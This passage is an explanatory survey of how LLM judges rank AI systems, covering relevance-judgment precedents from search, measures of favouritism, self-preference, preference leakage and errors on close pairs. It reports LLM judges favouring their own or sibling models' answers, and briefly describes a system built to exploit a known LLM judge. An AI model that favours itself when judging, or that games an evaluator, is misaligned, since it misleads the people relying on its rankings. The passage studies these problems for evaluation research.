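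They tried the idea on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. First, they used GPT-4's answers (84% accurate) as the key to rank Claude Sonnet and invented systems made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. In a second test, which used only real systems, they used Llama 3 70B's answers (79% accurate) to rank the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The order in this test changed a great deal but did not reverse completely.

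In both tests, the judge had to answer the questions itself. A judge that reads two finished answers might notice a mistake it would have made on its own, so the danger is probably smaller where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result: the ranking is right, given enough data, if the judge's bias on every system is less than half the smallest gap between any two. This condition puts no direct limit on the number of errors. (Their main theorem, on how many human labels a judge can save, concerns the correction of such biases.)

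### The precedent from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines met the same problem decades earlier. They compare engines on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a list of topics to search for, and relevance judgments. A person, called the assessor, makes these judgments by marking documents as relevant to a topic or not. An engine scores well if it places relevant documents near the top of its results. Its score therefore depends on many individual judgments, and people often disagree about which documents are relevant.

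Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether disagreement between assessors changed the ranking of search systems. She worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the TREC evaluations of such systems. Fourteen assessors produced three independent sets of judgments (NIST conference slide, *Experiment 1*) covering 48 topics (Voorhees's lecture slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*). She combined the sets in many ways, using one assessor's judgments for one topic and another's for the next, and ranked the systems again under each combination.

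The assessors agreed poorly, but the system rankings hardly changed. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports an overlap of around 0.4 between two assessors, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide with the results, gives a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings, while Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for the same work. Both figures mean that about 95% or more of system pairs kept their order.

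This is probably the best-known evidence that unreliable single judgments can yield reliable rankings, but two features of the experiment favoured that outcome. The systems had no particular connection with any assessor. The combinations also mixed different people's judgments across topics, so one person's habits affected only some topics. An LLM judge usually marks every prompt, so any habit it has affects the whole ranking. Voorhees warned in the lecture slides that in test collections "bias is much worse than incompleteness", and that a small, fair set of judgments is better than a larger one that may be biased. She was writing about which documents get judged at all, but the same reasoning applies to judges A and B.

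Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a newer collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019. It has 43 short questions with no explanation of what the searcher wanted, and four grades of relevance instead of two. Eight researchers judged the passages again, two for each question. Their agreement with the original assessors was low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.19 on four grades and between 0.28 and 0.31 on two. The system rankings were again stable, with a tau of 0.88 between the rankings from the new judgments and those from the old.

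The exceptions were mostly newer systems, and rankers that used an LLM or had learned from one's output changed rank the most under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers, after years of work on the same collection, have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. If so, those systems benefit from an offset even when the judges are human.

### Where the precedent breaks down

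Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, recalls that Voorhees's result surprised him enough to try random judgments. In a 2001 experiment, he and two colleagues picked documents at random from those the systems had retrieved and called them relevant. The best systems looked like the worst under these labels, which had no link to actual relevance.

Aslam and Savell later explained why. A random choice from everything the systems retrieved tends to pick documents that many systems found, so a system is penalised for finding good documents that the others miss. Random labels therefore favoured typical systems. A search for random error in single labels would have missed this bias, even though it was large in the totals.

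Soboroff argues that LLM judgments have a similar fault. The labels define a perfect score, so a system that improves on them is marked as if it had made mistakes. He concludes that an LLM's judgments cannot measure systems that are better than that LLM, unless the judge has information the systems lack, such as human judgments on the same topics. He is right that no system can score higher than the labels, but his argument is too strong as a claim about rankings. A judge with random errors can correctly rank two systems that are both better than itself, though it will understate their scores. The ranking goes wrong when the systems and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, as in Dorner and colleagues' example.

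That is a real possibility when LLMs both rank search results and judge them. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested for it on the 2019 collection and its 2020 successor, with four versions of Google's Gemini as judges. They compared 14 systems, of which one was BM25, a traditional keyword method, and seven used LLMs to reorder BM25's results. The other six were "oracles" that the researchers built from the human labels. One oracle sorted BM25's results perfectly by those labels, and the rest were copies of it with a few of the best and worst results swapped.

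The table shows some of the scores on the 2019 collection. They run from 0 to 1 and rise as relevant passages move up the first ten results.

| System | Scored with human labels | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| LLM ranker, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| LLM ranker, RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
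| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Four of the six oracles ranked above every LLM ranker under the human labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels put every LLM ranker above every oracle. The tau between its ranking of all 14 systems and the human ranking was only 0.08, although its agreement with the human labels was ordinary. On a two-grade scale its kappa was 0.46, higher than the kappa between the new and old human assessors in Parry and colleagues' study, which used a different sample of passages from the same collection.

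The judge did far better within each group. Its tau was 0.60 for the six oracles and, calculated from the published scores, 0.86 for BM25 and the seven LLM rankers. On the 2020 collection, the figures are 0.87 and 0.79, compared with 0.14 for all systems together. The offset model predicts this pattern when a judge overrates one whole group. The offset cancels in comparisons within a group, so these are mostly right, but it makes comparisons between groups wrong.

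Balog and colleagues read the reversal as a strong bias towards LLM-based rankers. Part of the reversal may instead come from how they built the oracles. An oracle sorted by one set of human labels gets the highest possible score from those labels, even where they are wrong, and a second group of people would probably score it lower. Parry and colleagues' results suggest how much lower. When they turned their new assessors' judgments into rankings and scored them with the original labels, even the best version reached only about 0.81, close to the best LLM rankers in their study. A fairer test of the judge would also score the oracles with new human labels.

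Other evidence from search is more favourable to LLM judges. Balog and colleagues review several studies in which LLM and human judgments ranked large, varied sets of systems in similar orders. They point out that a high correlation is easier to reach on such sets and can hide errors in the order of the best systems. They also describe a system built to exploit a publicly known LLM judge. The system came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one.

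## Judges that favour or penalise particular systems

Researchers identify which systems a judge overrates or underrates by comparing its results for each system with human results for that system. Pair accuracy doesn't show this bias. Researchers have proposed several measures of it, and the amount they find depends on which measure they use.

### Bias as a shift in the win rate

Gera and colleagues start from the win rates between pairs of systems, leaving out ties. For each system, they subtract the human win rate from the judge's win rate against every opponent and average the differences:

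bias towards X = average over opponents of (judge's win rate for X − human win rate for X)

Suppose people prefer system X to three opponents on 80%, 70% and 60% of prompts, and the judge prefers X on 92%, 82% and 72%. The judge's bias towards X is then 12 percentage points.

Some of those 12 points may not be specific to X. Many judges exaggerate every gap between systems, raising the win rates of all strong systems and lowering those of all weak ones. This tendency is called decisiveness. To account for it, Gera and colleagues fit a curve that predicts each judge's usual win rate for a pair from the human win rate, and measure bias as the deviation from that curve. If this judge usually turns human win rates of 80, 70 and 60% into 90, 78 and 65%, the corrected bias towards X falls to about 4 points.

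A judge's overall bias is the standard deviation of these corrected biases over all systems. Among the 48 judges it ranged from 0.061 to 0.140, so a system's win rate was typically off by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the judge. Noise in the human votes is too small to explain biases this large. Each pair of systems had an average of about 117 votes and each system had about 33 opponents, so chance would add only about one percentage point to a system's bias.

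Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, and often ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. So many judges may share a bias because LLMs have a preference in common, or because the voters and the judges saw different prompts and answers. For example, every competent judge would show a positive bias towards a system that does unusually well on the Arena Hard prompts.

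Judges with a larger spread of biases tended to rank systems less well, with a correlation of −0.56 between the spread and tau. Some correlation is expected, because both numbers come from comparing the judge with the same voters, and a judge can hardly misplace a system without misstating its win rates. It is surprising that the correlation isn't stronger. The three judges with the smallest spreads, all of which used the probability of "yes", had taus of only 0.66 to 0.77. Two of them gave win rates closer to 50% than the voters did, which put systems so close together that even a small bias could swap them.

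### Favi-Score: which system each error helps

Researchers in machine translation had already run into this problem with automated metrics, which are programs that score translations. To measure it, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, take two systems and look only at the comparisons where the metric disagrees with the human rater. An error that turns one system's win into a win for the other counts 2, and an error that turns a win into a tie or a tie into a win counts 1. Errors that help the first system are positive and errors that help the second are negative. The Favi-Score is the average over all errors, so it runs from −2 to 2. It also equals

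Favi-Score = (metric's margin − human margin) / number of errors

where the margin is the first system's wins minus the second's.

In one example, human raters judged 300 comparisons, with 100 wins for each system and 100 ties. A metric that turns ten of the second system's wins into wins for the first gets a score of 2. A metric that makes ten such errors in each direction makes twice as many errors, but it gets a score of 0 and leaves the margin between the systems unchanged. A score of 0 always preserves the order of the two systems.

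The Favi-Score divides by the number of errors, so it measures how one-sided the errors are rather than how much they change the result. A metric with a single error scores at least 1 in absolute value, even if that error has little effect on the result. By contrast, if a metric makes 500 errors in 1,000 comparisons and scores only 0.1, its errors shift the margin between the two systems by 50, which can reverse a human result of 520 to 480.

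Random errors also produce a nonzero Favi-Score when one system is better, because they turn more of its wins into losses than the reverse. If people prefer X on a share w of prompts, with no ties, a judge that errs at random gets a score of 2 × (1 − 2w) towards X. At w = 0.8 this is −1.2, which looks like strong favouritism towards the weaker system, even though random errors don't reverse the systems' order. JuStRank's correction accounts for this, because its fitted curve largely captures how random errors move win rates towards 50%.

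Von Däniken and colleagues applied the Favi-Score to metrics for translation, summaries and chatbots. Scores tended to be larger for pairs of systems that a metric ranked in the wrong order, but the correlation between the size of the score and correct ranking was weak (rho = −0.25). The size of the score had almost no correlation with accuracy on single comparisons (−0.01). A metric's accuracy on a pair of systems therefore gave little idea of how one-sided its errors were.

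Their main example comes from WMT-22, the 2022 round of an annual machine translation competition, and compares eight English-to-German translation systems and one set of human translations, called ref-B. COMET-22, a metric trained to predict human ratings, agreed with the raters on 22 of 36 system comparisons (61.1%). The raters ranked ref-B and a system called Online-W at the top. COMET-22 ranked ref-B much lower than the raters did, and another system, QUARTZ, much higher. It also disfavoured a system called M2M100, but the rankings alone don't show this because M2M100 came last in both the raters' ranking and COMET-22's.

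The treatment of ties can change how biased a metric looks. Human raters preferred Online-W to JDExploreAcademy in 24.1% of cases and the reverse in 18.6%, a margin of 5.5 points. COMET-22, which almost never produces a tie, scored Online-W higher in 57.5% of cases and lower in 42.2%, a margin of 15.3 points. Von Däniken and colleagues cite this as an example of an exaggerated lead. Without ties, Online-W's win rate is 56.4% for the human raters and 57.7% for COMET-22. JuStRank's measure leaves ties out, so it would show a bias of about one point here.

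### SysDep: one metric score, different human scores

Three of the same researchers developed a measure for metrics that give scores. According to von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, a metric score should correspond to the same human score whichever system it is for, just as a measuring stick shouldn't change length with the object it measures. They test this in three steps:

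1. Pool the translations of all systems and work out the average human score that goes with each metric score.
2. Use this relationship to convert each system's metric scores to the human scale, and average them.
3. Subtract the system's actual human average. The result, the expected deviation, is positive if the metric overrates the system.

SysDep is the largest deviation minus the smallest. It therefore describes the worst-treated pair of systems, whereas JuStRank's spread describes all systems together.

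The table shows five of the 15 Chinese-to-English systems from WMT 23, scored by XCOMET, the best metric in that year's competition. Experts marked the errors in each translation and deducted points according to severity, so a perfect translation scores 0.

| System | Human average | Average converted from XCOMET | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 |
| GPT-4 | −2.31 | −2.80 | −0.49 |
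| Online-A | −3.79 | −3.81 | −0.03 |
| Online-M | −5.43 | −4.91 | +0.53 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | −4.58 | +2.00 |

SysDep is 2.82 points, more than half the distance between the best and worst human averages. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponds to a human score of about −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT but −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy. XCOMET swaps the top two systems and moves NLLB-Greedy up from 15th to 12th. Online-A's deviation is almost zero, but it drops two places because XCOMET overrates the two systems just below it. XCOMET still orders 95 of the 105 system pairs correctly.

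SysDep can be large even when the ranking is mostly right, because ordinary noise also raises it. A metric that assigned random scores would treat all systems alike, but its scores would carry no information about quality, so step 2 would give every system the same average. That average would be too low for the best system and too high for the worst, and SysDep would equal the full gap between them, 4.47 points. The study's deliberately unfair baseline, which gave each system a fixed score based on its name plus some noise, had a SysDep of 4.53, so SysDep barely distinguishes the two metrics. XCOMET's deviations partly fit the pattern expected from noise, with negative values at the top of the ranking and large positive ones at the bottom.

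To check that the results weren't due to chance, von Däniken and colleagues repeatedly split single systems' ratings in half and treated the halves as separate systems. For XCOMET on Chinese to English, the largest SysDep from these splits was 0.68, far below the observed 2.82. For English to German, the figures were 2.44 and 2.83, which is much less convincing. The check rules out sampling error but not the pull towards the middle, because two halves of one system's output have about the same quality.

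The lowest SysDep on Chinese to English, 1.58, belonged to GEMBA-MQM, which is a prompted LLM. It also overrated NLLB-Greedy, by 1.26 points.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Many researchers suspect that LLM judges favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on text summaries and found that leading models could recognise their own and preferred them. When they fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the preference rose or fell accordingly, which suggests that recognition partly causes the preference.

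The size of this preference is hard to measure because a strong model often writes the better answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that the usual measure, the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives others, mixes bias with quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that, in their data, a common statistic for family preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' actual strength, so it measured little besides strength.

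Awuni and colleagues separated favouritism from answer quality by holding the answers fixed and comparing judges. If a Llama judge rates Llama answers higher than judges from other families rate the same answers, quality cannot be the reason. They tested four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) with 9,312 judgments, and found that judges from every family favoured that family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. However, these judges were unreliable. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, more than the 50% expected if the judges had chosen at random.

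Other studies control for quality in different ways:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to adjust for quality, and still finds that some of its nine judges, including GPT-4o, favour themselves.
- Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Stronger models often showed more self-preference.
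- Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. They found that strong models prefer their own answers largely because those answers are better.
- Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for the fact that judges make more mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers. Only 51% of the self-preference findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

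Self-preference therefore seems to be real in some judges but smaller than early measurements suggested. Gera and colleagues found no consistent effect in the 20 judge set-ups, based on five LLMs, that they could test on a system using the same LLM. Ten were biased towards that system and ten against it. Only four of the biases in favour were statistically significant, and three of those came from Llama 3 70B. The bias also depended on the form of the verdict. Llama 3.1 70B overrated itself by 16 points when it gave a label and underrated itself by 5 when it compared answers with the anchor.

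This doesn't necessarily conflict with Awuni and colleagues' result. In Gera and colleagues' data, a judge's bias towards any system was typically 6 to 14 points, and a self-preference of 3 to 8 points is easy to miss among errors of that size. Measuring bias against voters' ratings can also hide self-preference. If every other judge underrates a system by 10 points and the system's own model underrates it by only 5, that model favours itself relative to the other judges but still shows a negative bias.

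A few points of self-preference can reorder systems of nearly equal strength but will rarely move one far up a ranking. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the choice of model families for the judge panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

### Judges from three companies on the same battles

For each provider, Han and Kim measured how far each of their five judges departed from the voters, using battles in which exactly one of the two systems came from that provider. The table shows the differences in percentage points. A positive number means the judge was more favourable to the provider's systems than the voters were.

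| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

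On average, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite were 17, 13 and 19 points more favourable to their own provider than to the others. Haiku was 14 points less favourable to its own, and Luna showed no clear preference.

Flash-Lite seems to favour its own provider and Haiku to penalise its own, but their rows are nearly the same. Both favour Google and OpenAI, whose four systems the voters ranked first to fourth, and both mark down Anthropic, whose three systems the voters ranked last. Both judges seem to be exaggerating the voters' preferences, which is decisiveness rather than bias for or against a company. Flash-Lite scores Google's systems only 3 points higher than Haiku does. Han and Kim did not correct for decisiveness, so their figures for these two judges probably overstate the role of the provider.

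The evidence of family preference is stronger for Opus and Sonnet, because they favour Claude models that voters placed at the bottom. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while both judges ranked it fourth. But Luna, an OpenAI model, favours Anthropic's systems more than either of them does, so something about these systems' answers may appeal to certain judges regardless of family. The columns for Mistral and Alibaba are each based on a single system, so they are weak evidence of how judges treat those companies' systems in general.

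Han and Kim also describe an analysis Arena published in September 2026, in which 12 models judged 1,460 English battles. Unlike Han and Kim's sample, Arena's included battles where the judge had written one of the answers. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. They also agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

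### Length, wording and style

Judges can also favour a system for the length or style of its answers. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (2025) lists preferences for the longer answer, the answer shown first and the judge's own answer among the common biases of LLM judges. Showing the answers in both orders controls for position bias but not length bias, because an answer's length is the same in either order.

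Wording may also explain part of self-preference. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability each judge assigned to the text of the answers, and controlling for it reduced the family effect by 61%. A judge may prefer text that resembles what it would have written, and models from one family write alike. Awuni and colleagues treat the result as a description of the data, not as proof of the cause.

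Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, edited judges' answers to test the role of wording. Replacing a few words with synonyms made judges favour their own answers less, but the preference came back when the edits removed differences in style more thoroughly. Mahbub and Feng suggest that judges can recognise their own answers by content as well as by style. Alternatively, a judge may prefer its own reasoning because it makes the same mistakes when judging as it did when answering.

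How much style contributes to the biases reported in JuStRank is unknown. Gera and colleagues suggest that judges may use stylistic cues to identify answers from strong systems, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Systems built with the judge's help

Some systems match a judge's preferences because their developers used that judge, or a related model, to build them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) studied judges that rate "student" models related to them, such as students trained on text the judge had generated. The judges favoured their students across several models and benchmarks. Li et al. consider this bias harder to detect than those already known. A check for self-preference would miss it because the student has a different name and often a different developer.

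In search, developers use LLM judges to reorder results, filter training data and produce training labels. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this can gradually make a leaderboard unreliable. Researchers first confirm that a judge agrees with people on current systems. Developers then build the judge's signal into new systems because it improves them. Eventually most systems on the leaderboard use that signal, and the judge ranks them by how closely they match it. The earlier check no longer applies because it covered a different set of systems.

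In the article's extreme example, if the relevant documents were defined as the top 20 results of BM25, the keyword method, BM25 would get a perfect score without being any better at search.

Using a judge in this way can still produce a real improvement. According to the same article, human assessors also preferred search results that an LLM judge had reordered. The judge may therefore correctly rate such a system above its predecessor but misjudge the size of the improvement, or wrongly rank the system above one built without the judge. This fits Balog and colleagues' results, in which the judges ordered LLM rankers fairly well among themselves but placed them all above the oracles.

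The article also questions the usual precautions, such as using several judges or varying the prompt, because developers can build anything in the evaluator into their systems too. This is true in principle, but the harm depends on how many developers do it and how closely they follow the judge, neither of which the article measures.

### Bias or a difference in taste

Every measure described here treats the human result as correct. Von Däniken and colleagues acknowledge that favouritism, as they define it, is always relative to a particular set of human ratings. A judge that differs from the human raters may be treating a system unfairly, or it may be consistently applying a different standard.

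Han and Kim found that Opus and Sonnet agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. One explanation they offer is that larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. If so, some of the apparent bias towards Claude models could be sounder judgment of their answers. They cannot test this with their data, because each battle has one vote and no independent check of whether the answers were right.

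Other human references depend less on taste. The WMT 23 experts marked specific translation errors, so XCOMET's inflated scores for NLLB-Greedy are hard to defend as a legitimate preference. Taste matters even less in maths and code, where a test can show which answer is correct.

Whether it is an error for a judge's taste to differ from the voters' depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the goal is to predict Arena's leaderboard, any disagreement with the voters is an error, whatever its cause. But a judge that ignores charm and formatting may be more useful than the voters for finding the most accurate system. Arena now publishes a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as human preference, so a judge could look biased when compared with one leaderboard and fair when compared with the other.

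A bias that the judge shares with human voters is harder to notice. If both reward long answers, the judge's win rates match the human ones and its measured bias is zero, even if the extra length adds nothing. Detecting the bias requires an outside standard, such as checkable answers, expert ratings or pairs of answers that differ only in length.

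## Close pairs, distant pairs and exaggerated gaps

Pair accuracy counts every wrong choice the same, although the effects on a ranking can differ greatly. If two texts are nearly equal in quality, people also disagree about which is better, so a judge that picks the "wrong" one has made a small mistake at most. Picking the worse text is a real failure when the other is far better.

### Why errors on distant pairs do more damage

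Brocai and Becker start from the Bradley-Terry model. If the strengths of two texts differ by Δ, the chances of the two possible outcomes are related by

ln P(stronger text wins) − ln P(weaker text wins) = Δ

With a gap of 0.2, the stronger text wins 55% of the time, so reversing a verdict barely changes how well the model fits. With a gap of 3, it wins 95% of the time, and a reversed verdict is 20 times less probable than the expected one. Brocai and Becker conclude that reversed verdicts are strong evidence of error on distant pairs, but ordinary noise on close pairs, where they average out over many comparisons.

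This explains how surprising an error is, but not how much it harms the ranking. If every text is compared with every other text once, each reversed verdict moves one win from one text to the other, whatever the gap between them. The harm depends on whether these moves cancel out.

In an invented example, two judges compare all 21 pairs of seven ranked texts. One judge gets the six pairs of neighbours wrong, and the other gets the six most distant pairs wrong. Both have a pair accuracy of 71%.

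| Text, from best to worst | True wins | Wins with errors on neighbours | Wins with errors on the most distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

When the errors are on neighbouring pairs, text 2 wrongly loses to text 3 but wrongly beats text 1, so its total wins stay the same. These errors only create a tie at the top and another at the bottom. Errors on distant pairs all take wins from the best texts and give them to the worst, so the errors don't cancel out and the order disappears.

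Brocai and Becker found the same tendency in a simulation. They gave the items normally distributed strengths and drew human choices at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities. Every simulated judge agreed with the human choice on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges differed only in how their disagreements were distributed, from evenly across all pairs to mainly on distant pairs. The more a judge's disagreements fell on distant pairs, the worse it ranked the items, even though it agreed with the human choice more often on close pairs.

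The effect shrank when Brocai and Becker raised agreement, because all the judges then approached a perfect ranking. It was also smaller for judges that guessed on close pairs instead of actively contradicting people. Agreement of 60% is low, but it is within the range of Han and Kim's five judges.

### Six judges on two collections of texts

For an experiment with real judges, Brocai and Becker used 200 school reading texts, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays, which graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six LLMs judged pairs of these texts, seeing each pair in both orders. A judge's consistency is the share of pairs on which it picked the same text both times. These are the results for the reading texts:

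| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Rho with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Across the 12 results from the two collections, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the most distant pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant after a correction for testing several measures.

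A correlation of 0.56 is not negligible, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that 12 results are too few to detect moderate effects reliably. When calculated separately for each collection from their table, the correlation between overall consistency and ranking quality is 0.83 on the essays but only 0.37 on the reading texts. Much of the difference comes from Gemma-3-12B, which ranked the reading texts best but was the second least consistent judge. Consistency on distant pairs correlates strongly with ranking quality on both collections (0.99 and 0.81).

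Gemma-3-4B, the extreme case, kept its verdict on only 22% of the pairs of reading texts when their order was swapped. On the rest it chose whichever text came first, which Brocai and Becker count as a tie. About half of the pairs it did decide came from the most distant quarter, and these verdicts were enough to rank the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano did. But these two models were the weakest rankers of the six on this collection, so the result doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless.

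The experiment tested whether judges agree with themselves and did not compare their choices on single pairs with people's, so the claim about human agreement rests on the theory and the simulation. Brocai and Becker also used small models as judges, because larger ones did too well on these texts to show clear differences.

The experiment is also limited because the judges ranked texts, not systems. Unlike a single text, a system varies in quality from answer to answer, so two systems of very different strength will still produce many pairs of answers that are close in quality, and two similar systems will produce some pairs that are far apart. The experiment doesn't show whether the distance between systems or between individual answers matters more on a leaderboard.

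### When every pair is close

Good performance on distant pairs is little help to a developer who wants to know which of two versions of the same model is better, because those versions are a close pair. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and leaderboards fill up with similar models.

Gao and colleagues tested judges on such cases with a restricted version of Kendall's tau that counts only pairs of systems whose Arena scores differ by no more than a chosen limit. They also left out pairs with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, because the human order of those pairs is uncertain. As they lowered the limit, tau fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and the Alpaca Eval prompts, tau dropped by 0.25 for systems about 40 Arena points apart.

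Forty points is a small difference. Arena's scores follow the chess convention, so the win rate of the better system is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For an Elo gap of 40, people would be expected to prefer the better system in only 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1)), or 55.7%, of comparisons.

Over all pairs of systems, GPT-4o's tau on these prompts was about 0.75 when it simply picked the better answer. If the drop for close pairs started from that value, their tau was about 0.50, and the judge would order three in four close pairs correctly, compared with seven in eight pairs overall.

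Some of this loss is unavoidable. A judge with 70% accuracy and purely random errors, comparing two systems directly on the 805 prompts of Alpaca Eval, would have a 90% chance of ordering them correctly if they were 40 points apart, and a 74% chance if they were 20 points apart. Gao and colleagues' rankings also draw on comparisons with other systems, which should reduce the noise somewhat. Their results don't show how much of the loss comes from noise and how much from bias.

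The pattern is older than LLM judges, and Gao and colleagues based their measure on earlier work on summaries. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth found that automatic metrics correlated weakly or even negatively with human ratings when systems were close, but nearly perfectly when systems were far apart. A single correlation for a whole leaderboard therefore depends partly on how widely its systems differ.

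### A few bad systems can make a judge look good

The effect is strongest when a few systems are much worse than the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) studied it with data from the 2019 WMT translation competition. WMT judged metrics by Pearson's r, a correlation that depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Of the 22 English-to-German systems, two were far below the others.

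| Metric | r with all 22 systems | r without the two outlying systems |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the original sentence, without using a human translation. Its high r of 0.92 came entirely from the two outlying systems. Among the other 20, its scores had no linear relationship with quality. The outlying systems also hid a difference between good and mediocre metrics. With all 22 systems included, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, seemed nearly as good as ESIM, a trained neural metric.

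Outlying systems can also make a metric look worse than it is. On English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its r was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. On Gujarati to English, removing the one outlying system raised BLEU's r from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the figure without outliers, because it can hide a serious error on an easy case.

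To decide which systems are outliers, they use only the human scores, so that a metric's own errors play no part:

robust score = (system's score − median score) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They remove any system whose robust score is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Because the formula uses medians, outliers have little influence on the cut-off.

This problem affects Kendall's tau much less. Among 22 systems there are 231 pairs, and 41 of them include at least one of two outlying systems. A judge that ordered those 41 correctly and did no better than chance on the rest would have a tau of only 0.18. But tau counts a swap between two almost equal systems as a full error. Spearman's rho also penalises such swaps, which is why WMT replaced it with Pearson's r in 2014.

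Correlations can also be unstable when only the top few systems on a leaderboard are compared. In the 2019 German-to-English data, BLEU's correlation with human scores (r) was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues suggest that low correlations among a few close systems may be due to chance, because the systems' human scores may not differ significantly. Gao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by leaving out pairs of systems whose confidence intervals overlap.

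### Judges that exaggerate the gaps

Decisiveness is a judge's tendency to exaggerate gaps between systems, which makes close systems easier to separate. In Gera and colleagues' study, when people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, the judge Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time.

The curve they use to correct for this is the cumulative beta distribution with both of its parameters set to the same value, α, which also serves as their measure of decisiveness. At α = 1 the judge's win rates match the human ones. Higher values push them towards 0 or 1, and lower values pull them towards 0.5. The formula gives these win rates:

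| Human win rate | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

When α is a whole number, the curve gives the chance that a majority of 2α − 1 people would prefer a system if each preferred it with probability equal to the human win rate. With α = 3, the judge's win rates look like those from a majority vote of five people. A judge can therefore be more decisive than a single voter simply because it is less erratic.

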